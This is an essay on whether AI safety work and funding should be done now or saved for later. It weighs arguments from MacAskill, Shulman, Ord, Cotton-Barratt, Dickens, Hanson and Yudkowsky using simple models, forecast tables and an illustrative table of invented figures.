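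The amount of safety work needed may also have grown. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety workers. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on the total staff of AI companies, which includes salespeople and lawyers. If it is right, and each new capability creates new safety problems, then the number of problems is growing faster than the number of people working on them. An extra safety worker would then be less redundant than the table suggests.

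When W is small, the logarithm overstates the value of an extra hour. That value rises without limit as W approaches zero, so the formula makes the first hour infinitely valuable. MacAskill's S-shaped curve is more plausible in that range.

### Would someone else have done the work anyway?

Another problem is that the calculation measures how much an hour adds at the time. For a future danger, what matters is how much more people know when they need the knowledge. Suppose they will need it in 2035, by which time the field will have done 20,000 researcher-years of work. An extra year of research in 2002 solves an easy problem that somebody would otherwise have solved in 2016. In 2016 that person moves on to the next problem instead, and everyone after them does the same. By 2035 the field has done 20,001 researcher-years, the same total as if the extra year had been added in 2026.

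If workers are equally effective whenever they work, the two extra years are therefore worth the same, even though the first solved an easy problem and the second a hard one, because somebody else would otherwise have solved the easy problem. Once we allow for better knowledge, the later year is worth more, as in the inductive argument. Early research keeps an advantage if people need the results before 2035, or if later research has to go through many steps that can't be hurried.

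The early worker may also have brought people into the field who wouldn't have come otherwise. Shulman's argument is strongest here. If the field grows by 21% a year and its founders made that growth start a year sooner, total researcher-years by 2035 would be about 21% higher, an increase of 4,200. If this took the founders ten researcher-years, each of those years led to 420 more. If they brought the growth forward by only a month, each still led to about 32.

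We don't know which figure is closer. The field's fastest growth began around 2020, when AI systems were improving rapidly, so many of the people who joined might have done so without the early institutes. But several of the ideas and organisations they found came from a very small group of founders and donors. If that group affected the timing of the field's growth even slightly, some of the hours they spent were more valuable than almost any research hour today. That would not make 1960 a good year to work on AI safety, because interest might have died out again long before anyone built suitable systems.

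MacAskill remarked in his exchange with Shulman that the most valuable situation is one in which people know a lot but very few of them care about the long-run future. AI safety came closest to this from about 2014 to 2018, when researchers knew from deep learning what kind of systems to study, and fewer than 100 people were studying how to make them safe. If founding organizations and recruiting count as direct work, the value of an hour of work probably peaked around then or somewhat earlier and has fallen since. If only research counts, the value has very probably risen since the 1950s, but whether it has kept rising since 2018 depends on how many of the easy problems other people would have solved anyway.

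## Whether the trend will continue, and whether later people can still act

Even if an hour of safety work is worth more today than in the 1950s, it may not be worth still more in 2036. The second premise of the inductive argument is that knowledge and opportunities will keep increasing. The conclusion also requires that the outcome still be open later, because people can't use what they know to change an outcome that is already settled.

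The claim that knowledge will keep growing is the safer half of the premise, but people may learn when AI will transform the world too late to prepare for it. Ord thinks they are very unlikely to learn this until the transformation is already happening, and he argues that they will then have time only for blunt and ineffective responses. Researchers may therefore learn more every year about how AI systems behave and still not know how soon the transformation will come.

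In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill lists several opportunities that might still lie ahead, including a last world war that leaves a single global culture, the founding of a world government, and the settlement of other solar systems. Settlement might suit patient altruists especially well, because if it brings returns only over very long periods and most people at the time care little about the distant future, altruists could buy enormous influence cheaply. He compares this to the Louisiana Purchase, in which the United States paid about $250 million in today's money for what is now 23.3% of its territory. These are reasons for an altruist with a very long-lived fund to wait, but a chance to buy solar systems in the year 3000 wouldn't make AI safety work any more valuable in 2036.

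Knowledge can also keep growing after influence has collapsed. A footnote to the same post quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined in *The Abolition of Man* that people in one dominant age learn to make their descendants whatever they please. In his scenario, later generations have wonderful machines, but the people of the dominant age have already decided how their descendants will use them.

### Pre-emption and a growing population

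In the comments on the post, Shulman gave two reasons to expect influence to fall in the long run. One is that as the population grows, each person and each dollar becomes a smaller part of the whole. Shulman compared the settlement of other solar systems with the later settlement of other galaxies. If the two periods are about equally likely to decide the long-run future, but the second has billions of times as many people, we should expect one person's resources to matter far less in the second.

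The other reason is pre-emption. Shulman gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation dies out or settles into a permanent state. The chance that the future is still open after *t* years is then 0.999^t, which is 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. So the chance that the decisive event happens in any particular distant year is tiny, mostly because it will probably have happened already. Shulman expected the risk to depend more on technology than on the date, rising as people approach the ability to make their civilisation's course permanent. He concluded that both factors strongly favour earlier times, provided that lock-in is a real possibility then and somebody cares about the long run.

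MacAskill called this a really important comment and said he should have included both factors in the post. But he thought Shulman went too far in ruling out influential people in very populous times. If people at some time know nothing useful, or have no pivotal moment to affect, their influence is zero, and a small population can't make up for that. Perhaps our attempts to improve the distant future will be no better than "a dart-throwing chimp" until we have computers the size of solar systems. The most influential people would then live when the population is enormous. Or perhaps nothing anyone does can change the long-run course of history. In that case, the most influential time is whenever people best know how to help their contemporaries, which is presumably far in the future.

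Shulman answered that he was talking about expected influence. A lottery ticket may turn out to be worth millions, but that doesn't make it a good investment. MacAskill's point is correct as arithmetic, so its importance depends on how likely it is that influence today is zero. Zero influence was a serious possibility for AI safety in 1960, but it is hard to believe today, because researchers can find faults in a working system and check whether a change removes them.

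Another commenter doubted that a smaller population always means more influence. If the population fell by 20% every century, each person would control a larger share of resources but would have fewer lives to affect. On this view, influence depends on whether a population is small compared with later ones.

The population factor matters little over ten years, because there will be only slightly more people in 2036 than today. The number of safety workers can grow much faster, which is the crowding problem from the previous section. Pre-emption can matter a lot if AI might cause extinction or lock-in within those ten years.

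The two factors led MacAskill to suggest another reason to save. The most influential people of the distant future might be a few million survivors rebuilding after a catastrophe, so a fund that reached them would be extremely valuable. Shulman replied that a nuclear war would probably destroy the fund too. He thought it made more sense to save in case a very large donor stopped giving, since that would leave other people's savings intact. Losing a large donor is a realistic worry in AI safety, where much of the money comes from a few people.

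### Counting the risk once

In his 2022 chapter, MacAskill excludes the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in from influentialness. A footnote leaves that risk to δ, a separate term in Trammell's model for the rate at which a donor discounts the future. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* objects that the chapter hardly uses the model elsewhere, so the model's structure is a poor reason to leave the risk undiscussed. In 2019, MacAskill had instead included the chance of having already been pre-empted among the things that reduce influence.

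Both methods work as long as the risk is counted exactly once. When the risk is in δ, the chapter's conclusion is only about how much good later people can do if they get the chance. Someone could read that conclusion as a reason to wait and forget the risk altogether. If an hour of safety work in 2046 would do three times as much good as an hour today, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will still be able to use it, the later hour has 0.9 times the expected value of today's.

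The risk of extinction also makes some direct work valuable to anyone who thinks later people will have more influence. One commenter on the 2019 post called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves every other problem to people who will be alive to solve it. Another replied that such work benefits all later generations, whereas saving mainly helps those who live at the decisive time. A third argued that if the risk of extinction were 1% this century and 10% in the next, we should probably still spend somewhat more than a proportionate share on the first risk, because people have to survive it before they can deal with the second.

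Similarly, a safeguard that prevents an AI catastrophe in 2028 preserves the chance for better-informed researchers to do good work in 2035. The more good we expect those researchers to do, the more valuable the safeguard is. So someone who accepts the inductive argument has an extra reason to work on dangers that could arrive before more influential people can act.

### One planet and unusually fast growth

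MacAskill himself gives two reasons to think the present is special: humanity still lives on one planet, and its growth can't last at the current rate. He considers the second the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, but thinks neither is strong enough.

The single-planet argument rests partly on the danger that one disaster could reach everyone. MacAskill points out that asteroids add very little to this danger. The yearly chance of a collision that a second planet would protect us from is about one in a hundred million. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and over 95% of those larger than 1 km, and there are several ways to deflect one. Many mammals survived the impact that ended the dinosaurs, and people are more numerous, more widespread and better equipped than those mammals were.

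Settling other planets would do little to protect people from the larger dangers. MacAskill cites Ord's estimate that total existential risk this century is about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. Such a system could kill people in two planetary systems almost as easily as in one.

The argument also bears on influence, because a small, closely connected civilisation is easier to affect as a whole. But MacAskill thinks this period could last a long time. Growth may slow, leaving people mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even when they spread through the solar system, they will still be able to communicate easily, since light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt. So being on one planet may make the next ten thousand years special, but not this decade in particular.

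Fast growth has the same limitation, and MacAskill thinks it may reduce the influence of people who care about the long run. If the world were stable and most people thought only about their own lifetimes, they would neglect projects whose benefits come much later, so patient altruists could choose the best of them. Rapid change removes that advantage because nobody can make reliable long-term plans.

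This last objection also counts against saving, which is a long-term plan. A researcher who tests a model this month depends much less on predictions about 2045 than one who builds an institute to be useful then. Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035, he suggests, other companies may lead the field, China may have caught up in making chips, and people who warned about AI may have lost influence because their predictions seemed not to come true. High unemployment might also have made strict regulation of AI much more popular. Opportunities can therefore shrink or grow a good deal without extinction or lock-in.

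### Getting resources to later people

A commenter on the 2019 post objected that nobody knows how to pass resources reliably to future centuries, and that this is a strong reason to spend them now. MacAskill replied that a small fund could earn at least 2% a year, and that he didn't think the annual chance of losing it was that high. If the chance is 1% a year, the fund should on average grow to about 2.65 times its size in a century. He accepted that governments are more likely to seize a larger fund. Shulman added that a foundation with half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes.

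Another commenter was surprised that MacAskill mentioned seizure first, and thought the main problem was keeping the people in charge of the money faithful to its purpose. In the limited data on individuals, two groups appeared to lose their original values at 11% and 18% a year over five years. The commenter also guessed that charities with clear founding values keep them for about a decade after the founders leave. Very few institutions founded on firm principles, including religious ones, seemed to have kept them for a century.

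Losses at these rates would quickly outweigh the returns. With a 2% annual return and an 11% yearly chance that the money is diverted from its original purpose, $100 would have an expected value of $38 after ten years and less than one cent after a century.

MacAskill thought that altruists could do better than typical foundations. They could write a precise moral view such as classical utilitarianism into a fund's constitution, choose successors very carefully, and spread the money across many countries. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, left money to help apprentices start businesses, a purpose tied to the economy of his time. MacAskill also pointed out that some changes of purpose are improvements, because successors may know better than the founders what is worth doing. The commenter replied that many religious groups also had explicit creeds and planned their successions. To match MacAskill's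 figure, altruists would need a rate of loss about a tenth that of past institutions, which seemed unlikely but not impossible.

The same commenter noticed that a technology that could lock in values permanently would also let people keep a fund to its purpose. But the time to spend the fund would be when that technology arrived, so the technology would come too late to help anyone save for it.

Someone who saves for AI safety work in 2036 can avoid most of these problems by keeping control of the money. They still have to keep caring about AI safety, and a student they train may leave the field. The rates of 11% and 18% may be too high for experienced researchers, because they are based on people who had held their values for only one to six years. The commenter expected the losses to slow after that. But even a loss of a few per cent a year could cancel the ordinary return on savings.

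### Must the danger pass?

Thorstad's objection to urgent work is that reducing risk this century is worth an enormous amount only if the risk falls afterwards. One can see why with a simple version of the model he uses. Let each century that people survive be worth *v*, and let every century carry the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, their chance of surviving it rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The expected value of the future rises in the same proportion, and the gain works out as

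v × (1 − r) / r × fr / (1 − r) = f × v

If the risk is the same every century, removing this century's risk completely is worth one century of life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because later risks will soon end the future anyway. If the risk is 10% this century and zero afterwards, and survivors can expect 10,000 more centuries, removing it is worth 1,000 centuries.

This objection doesn't favour waiting, though. If the risk is the same in every century, an equal reduction next century is worth f × v only if people survive until then, so its expected value today is slightly lower. A persistent risk makes work to reduce extinction risk much less valuable whenever people do it. Waiting looks better if the risk will be higher later, or if later people will be better at reducing it.

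Shlegeris uses a similar point to limit the inductive argument. He agrees that influence may be rising now, partly because danger is growing. But the danger can't keep growing if humanity is to have a very long future, since the risk must eventually fall close to zero. He concludes that this is probably not the decisive decade but could well be the decisive century, so people should already be doing specific things to make the decisive decade go well.

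Shlegeris is therefore sympathetic to one kind of saving. People who expect to work more effectively on AI risk shortly before very capable AI arrives can spend the years until then building a field of researchers. He distinguishes this from accumulating general resources, perhaps for billions of years, with no particular use in mind. Someone preparing for a known event can choose useful skills and estimate when they will be needed.

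### A rule for waiting

To decide whether to do an hour of safety work now or some years from now, one has to weigh better knowledge against the risk of being too late. Let *a* be the yearly growth in what an hour of work achieves, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the opportunity closes, and *c* the yearly fall in the value of an extra hour because of crowding. If these rates are constant, an hour of work *t* years from now is worth

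[(1 + a) × (1 − q) × (1 − c)]^t

times as much as an hour today. Waiting pays if the expression in square brackets is greater than 1. When the rates are small, this is roughly the same as

a > q + c

Suppose an hour of work becomes 5% more effective each year and there is no crowding. An hour in 20 years would then achieve 2.65 times as much as an hour today, if the opportunity is still open. If the yearly chance of closing, *q*, is 2%, the opportunity has a 67% chance of still being open, and the later hour is worth about 1.8 times as much as an hour today. If *q* is 10%, that chance falls to 12%, and the later hour is worth about 0.3 times as much. The two hours are worth the same when *q* is about 4.8%, or about 1.8% if crowding reduces the value of an hour by 3% a year.

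The rule compares an hour of safety work now with an hour later, so it fits a researcher who is thinking of taking an unrelated job now and doing safety work later. Someone who invests the time in between can accept a higher risk. If an hour of teaching now leads to three hours of safety work in ten years, teaching is worthwhile as long as each of those later hours is worth more than a third as much as an hour of safety work today.

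Some work also takes years to have any effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years, including planning, writing, publication, and a year or more for people to read it and respond. A book begun in 2031 would therefore depend on the opportunity still being open in 2036.

### How soon AI could close the opportunity

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will become powerful enough to close the opportunity. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. This threshold is also the deadline for alignment work. In March 2026 he put the median date at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. According to Wiblin's account of an interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours later that year, Ord kept the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

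Ord discusses several other forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2032 for AI that learns office jobs as easily as a person does. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

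The table converts each median date into an average yearly chance of arrival, counting from 2026. If the arrival of such AI always closed the opportunity, people would have a 50% chance of still being able to act at the median date. Leaving aside crowding, an hour of safety work at that date would have to achieve twice as much as an hour today to have the same expected value. The last column shows the yearly growth in effectiveness this requires.

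| Forecaster | Median | Average yearly chance until then | Growth needed for waiting to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | 16% | 19% a year |
| Patel | 2032 | 11% | 12% a year |
| Ord | 2038 | 6% | 6% a year |
| Erdil | 2045 | 4% | 4% a year |

A doubling in effectiveness by 2038 seems quite possible, because much of the present technology is less than ten years old. A doubling by 2030 is a much stronger claim. So someone who shares Ord's forecast might reasonably put off some work if crowding is mild. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's would need a special reason to put off any.

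These forecasts don't all describe the same event, and the arrival of powerful AI might not close the opportunity. Companies could automate remote work while people still had years to correct what the systems do. If powerful AI had only a 50% chance of closing the opportunity when it arrived, and human safety work otherwise stayed just as useful, there would be a 75% chance of still being able to act at the median date. The growth needed would then fall to about 2.4% a year on Ord's forecast and 7.5% on Kokotajlo's. The assumption that human work stays just as useful is optimistic, since AI systems might be doing much of it by then.

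An average also hides changes in the yearly chance. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that the threshold is crossed during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after, leaving 24% for later. If the threshold hasn't yet been crossed, the chance of crossing it in a given year is about 11% for the rest of this term, 15% in the next and 10% in the third. On this forecast, waiting is especially risky until early 2033 and somewhat less risky afterwards.

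Someone unsure which forecaster to believe shouldn't average their yearly chances of the opportunity closing. If a constant 16% and a constant 4% get equal weight, the chance that the opportunity is still open after 20 years is about 3% on the first view and 44% on the second, which averages to 24%. A constant 10% would give only 12%. With effectiveness growing at 5% a year, an hour of work in 20 years is therefore worth about 0.6 of an hour today, rather than the 0.3 implied by a constant 10%. The lower estimate matters more the further ahead one looks, because if the opportunity is still open after 20 years, the yearly chance of it closing was probably low. Shulman mentioned a similar argument by the economist Martin Weitzman for discounting the distant future at the lowest plausible rate.

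Forecasts can also change quickly. Ord shows that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected time to AI that outperforms people at every task fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Kokotajlo, however, has moved his forecast later since 2023, while Erdil has moved his earlier. A student who starts a five-year doctorate because a forecast leaves plenty of time may find halfway through that it no longer does.

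### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has more recently given the next few years much more importance than he did in his original argument. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, he and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. MacAskill also said in his 2025 interview that the next five or ten years are a special time for AI.

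This is hard to reconcile with part of his 2022 chapter, where he argued that people might stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, partly because the rapid progress of the last 250 years could well slow down. If AI might instead compress a century of progress into a few years, several technologies that could cause lock-in could arrive close together. The fast-growth argument then becomes much stronger, because it can favour the coming decade over the next few thousand years.

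He can accept all this and still believe the first premise of the inductive argument, that people have become more influential as they have learned more. He can also believe that people in 2030 will be more influential than people in 2026, because they will know more about the systems that matter. But if the next five or ten years are special because people will make decisions that are hard to reverse, whatever a donor saves for more influential people has to reach them within years, not centuries.

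## Which kinds of AI safety work gain from waiting

The waiting rule treats every hour of safety work the same, even though some tasks gain a lot from better information and others lose most of their value if done late. So two people with the same forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can both be right to do different things this year.

### Ord's five considerations

In his 2014 essay on timing, Ord gives one reason to do work later and four to do it earlier. The reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find out afterwards that AI wasn't the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that rules about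 AI research would have mattered more. A later start would have protected her from this bad luck. Similarly, someone who designed safeguards in 2014 for programs that played video games had to guess which would carry over to systems that write and run code.

Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, and changing it if not. Doing this early is better because every later year benefits. Suppose a hundred people are training as specialists in one kind of safeguard, and a month's inquiry would show that generalists will be more useful. In a ten-year effort, that inquiry would improve nine years of training if done in the first year, but only one if done in the ninth.

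Self-improvement covers training, better time management, political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Training is best done early because its benefits last. A safety researcher gains lasting benefit from learning to design sound experiments, but probably not from learning the quirks of one company's current model.

Growing a field, especially by recruiting, is most valuable while the field is small. Ord suggests treating growth as a lasting improvement once most potential members have joined. An organisation that used to raise $10,000 a year and can now raise $1 million is permanently stronger, even if it never grows again. An AI safety training programme might work the same way. In its early years, former students become the next teachers, and later it supplies a steady number of researchers.

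Some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order. Before a company can rely on a test for hidden aims in an AI model, someone has to decide what would count as a hidden aim, build models that are known to have one, show that the test finds them, and repeat this on more capable models. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says he thinks some ideas come only after people have spent a long time on a problem. His example is that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers, and someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments may need a similarly inventive way to prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement on AI.

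### How the 2014 advice looks now

Ord concluded that the following decade should include more course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that most research on specific risks should come in later decades. He relied on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and for leading AI researchers it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. Over that time, he expected the best career advice to shift from building the movement to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

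He also guessed, without measurements, at the size of the effects. Specific research in 2014 might well be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. If both guesses are right and both use later research as the baseline, an hour of good recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of specific research that year.

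He did allow for some early research. It can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, and give a movement something concrete to hold it together. He valued this research mainly for how it would help later work.

The record since then is mixed. The field has grown roughly tenfold since 2018, so early recruiters had plenty of growth to contribute to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits his exception for research that attracts other researchers. The 2017 work on learning goals from human judgements fits less well because companies used the method directly, and someone who followed the advice strictly would have postponed it. That doesn't show the advice was wrong on average, since hardly anyone in 2014 could have picked out that project.

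Twelve years after the Global Priorities Project posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forum featured it again and asked readers whether the movement had allocated its resources well. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times taken people and money away from efforts that were growing well. On that view, the movement should have followed Ord's advice more closely.

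The advice depends on the time remaining, which has shrunk. In 2014 the experts' median forecast was 26 years away, whereas Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away. If the number of recruits compounds at 20% a year, one extra person in 2014 would have become about 114 by 2040, but one extra person in 2026 would become only about 9 by 2038. Researchers can also see much more clearly what kind of system they have to make safe. Both changes favour direct work, so by Ord's 2014 reasoning a good deal of that work should be happening by now.

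In his March 2026 essay, Ord still argued against giving up slow projects, because they often do the most good if AI comes late, which partly offsets the risk that they finish too late. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. One of his examples is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years earlier and that now has hundreds of practitioners. But that field had ten years to grow, so its success is weak evidence about a field founded today.

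### Preparing for AI that comes early

A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do more direct work soon. Many people will be able to work on dangers that arrive late, but only those working now can prepare for dangers that arrive early, so the early dangers will receive less work in total. We can also more easily foresee what will help if AI arrives while the world is still much as it is today.

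He compared two problems: making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years (S), and making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L). Nobody knows how difficult either problem is, so he assumed logarithmic returns, as in the earlier estimate of crowding, but counted all the work that people will do before the deadline:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which gives

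0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So although these researchers thought early arrival much less likely, an extra hour on the early problem came out about three times as valuable.

This model assumes that work done today doesn't attract any later work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much work, so the ratio was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable.

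He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two, and concluded that neither problem was worth vastly more attention than the other. Like Ord, he also concluded that people working on the later problem should mainly try to recruit others. The estimates are too uncertain to support much more than these conclusions, since the ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest figure for every term, to 153, using the highest.

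Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the early problem for another reason. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who prepares for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted twenty years. Few people want to take that risk with their careers, even when the expected value is high.

In 2015, "within 20 years" meant before 2035. Kokotajlo's and Patel's current medians fall within that period, and Ord's falls just after it. For forecasters like these, early arrival is no longer unlikely, which removes the main factor against preparing for it. If the probabilities were equal and the other medians unchanged, the first model would give a ratio of 15, though those medians are also out of date.

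### A model for donors

Ord and Cotton-Barratt compare uses of labour, while Michael Dickens built a simple model of how fast donors should spend money on AI safety research. In the model, a single donor, who stands for everyone who funds the field, starts with a fixed sum. At the start of each decade, the donor decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AI as capable as people arrives at some unknown date. If too little research has been done by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, the AI is friendly and the donor can spend the remaining money on other good things.

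Written as a formula, the donor chooses the spending in each decade to maximise

Σ P(AI arrives in decade t) × P(research needed ≤ research done by t) × ln(M(t))

where M(t) is the money left, which changes from one decade to the next according to

M(t+1) = (1 + r) × (M(t) − s(t))

Here s(t) is spending and r is the investment return over ten years. Dickens models both the arrival date and the amount of research needed as log-normal, so either can be several times its median.

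Suppose a donor has 100 units of money and a single decade to decide about. Spending nothing leaves a 20% chance of a good outcome, and spending 30 units raises it to 40%. The expected value is 0.2 × ln(100) = 0.92 if the donor spends nothing and 0.4 × ln(70) = 1.70 if the donor spends 30 units, so the donor should spend.

Over many decades, the model recommends investing everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive in the current decade. Spending should rise to about 30% of the fund per decade once the median date is within a few decades, then fall if that date passes without AI. The speed depends a great deal on the forecast:

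| Median arrival of AI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines mean faster spending in the model, but the rate never goes above 5% a year. One reason is that money left over after AI arrives still has value. In an earlier version, where the donor cared only about preventing extinction, spending was much faster and sometimes reached 100% of the fund. The exact percentages also depend on the unit of money, which is arbitrary. Extinction counts as zero, but the logarithm of the remaining money changes depending on whether it is counted in dollars or millions of dollars, so the unit affects how bad extinction is compared with having less money.

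Dickens calls it a toy model and points out that it assumes money can turn into research instantly and on any scale. This assumption makes waiting look better than it is. A donor who spends nothing for 50 years will find no laboratories or experienced staff to fund in year 51. The model's ten-year steps are also too coarse for people who think AI might arrive in three years, because they have only one decision to make.

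A reader asked whether the model could also be applied to labour, with recruiting in place of investing. Dickens tried it, assuming that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting had a 20% rate of return, and that the median date for AI was 2050. The model's optimal plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens wasn't sure that this was the right way to model labour. The result resembles an extreme version of Ord's 2014 advice, and it leaves out serial depth.

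### Whether a few people could keep watch

If a danger is distant enough, perhaps nobody needs to do much about it except watch for signs that it is approaching. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* lists reasons to hurry that don't depend on one AI system suddenly taking over the world. For example, the first human-level systems may be cheaper to build without human values, so safer systems might never catch up. A commenter on the post answered that for any problem we will eventually want to work on, "a few people should work on it now" to track it and warn the rest of us, but that people were calling for much more than this. The commenter is evidently the economist Robin Hanson, since the people replying treat the blog post that started the argument as his.

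Hanson explained this position at greater length in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He argues that we will know more later and that the resources we save will have grown. He thinks it would have been absurd for people in the year 1000 to found a field to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, we should build a field only when we will need it in roughly the time it takes to build one.

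Hanson accepted a possible exception. If human-level AI might appear all at once, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about 0.5%, which he agreed was high enough to justify some preparation. But if progress comes from many small steps, as he thought it usually does, the arrival date varies much less around the average and people will see it coming. He believed at the time that AI was at least a century away, and he worried that early alarms would teach the public to ignore later ones. He returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022), where he wrote that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years.

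People who replied to his comment pointed out that this applies to money, not to researchers' time. Even for money, the case for saving depends on what the field lacks. If it is short of talented people rather than money, a donor who saves will only add to a large pool of funds that is already hard to turn into good research.

Hanson replied to the serial-depth argument that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources people devote to them, not on the time they take. One reader doubted this and compared AI alignment with general relativity, which 50 Einsteins wouldn't have discovered 50 times as fast. Another guessed that output in software development equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If safety research worked like that, it would take 100,000 people to do in 2 years what 10 people do in 10 years, because 10 × ln(10) = 2 × ln(100,000). The same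 reader added that if one insight by a small team would be enough, the chance of finding it rises roughly in proportion to the number of teams. Spending money late could then be very effective. AI safety probably contains problems of both kinds, so Hanson's advice is much better for some than for others.

Applying Hanson's test in 2026 leads to a different conclusion from the one he reached in 2019. The field took about seven years to grow tenfold, and several forecasters put powerful AI 4 to 12 years away. Hanson says people should build a field when these two periods are similar, as they now are. He also said that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs, and researchers now have working systems to study. Someone who still expects AI to take a century or more can keep the minimal position, but it now depends almost entirely on that forecast.

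### Nobody will ring a bell

Keeping watch works only if the watchers can recognise the signs and everyone else believes them. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that this won't happen, comparing the situation to a fire. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the smoke. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but once it rings, everyone knows that it is acceptable to leave.

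Eliezer Yudkowsky thought there would be no "fire alarm" for AI as capable as people. The signs would always be open to dispute, and experts would keep feeling that the goal was far away. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before the Wright brothers flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. An expert who doesn't yet see how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

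These examples are selected, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples show that expert doubt is poor evidence that a technology is far off, but they don't show that it is close. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers that looks less selective. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a date 44 years away, while those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave one 121 years away. Answers that depend so much on wording are unreliable.

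Yudkowsky's prediction that people would keep disagreeing has held up fairly well so far. Forecasters who study the same systems give median forecasts 15 years apart. But a person can act without waiting for everyone to agree. A donor could decide in advance to start spending when AI systems can complete a particular task, and write the decision down to avoid repeatedly moving the threshold. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He suggested that anyone who intended to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could think of, and publish it.

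The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of delay. Someone who waits for a clear warning may wait until it is too late. A student who starts a four-year doctorate is delaying for a fixed time, so the only risk is that four years may be too long.

### Four people in 2026

The right order of work depends on what someone can already do and on when the work has to be useful. Suppose a student, an experienced engineer, a theorist and a donor each want to contribute as much as possible before powerful AI arrives, which happens in either 2029 or 2046. The table gives their contributions in years of useful work by a capable safety researcher. All the figures come from invented assumptions.

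| Person and choice | AI in 3 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Student: research job now | 1.5 | 18 |
| Student: doctorate first | 0.6 | 24.8 |
| Engineer: research only | 3 | 20 |
| Engineer: one day a week training others | 2.4 | 25 |
| Theorist: present-day systems only | 2.1 | 14 |
| Theorist: ten-year theory project now | 0 | 19 |
| Theorist: the same project from 2036 | 2.1 | 27 |
| Donor: pay for research now | 1 | 1 |
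| Donor: save for 15 years, then pay for research | 0 | 2.1 |
| Donor: pay for training now | 0.7 | 3.3 |

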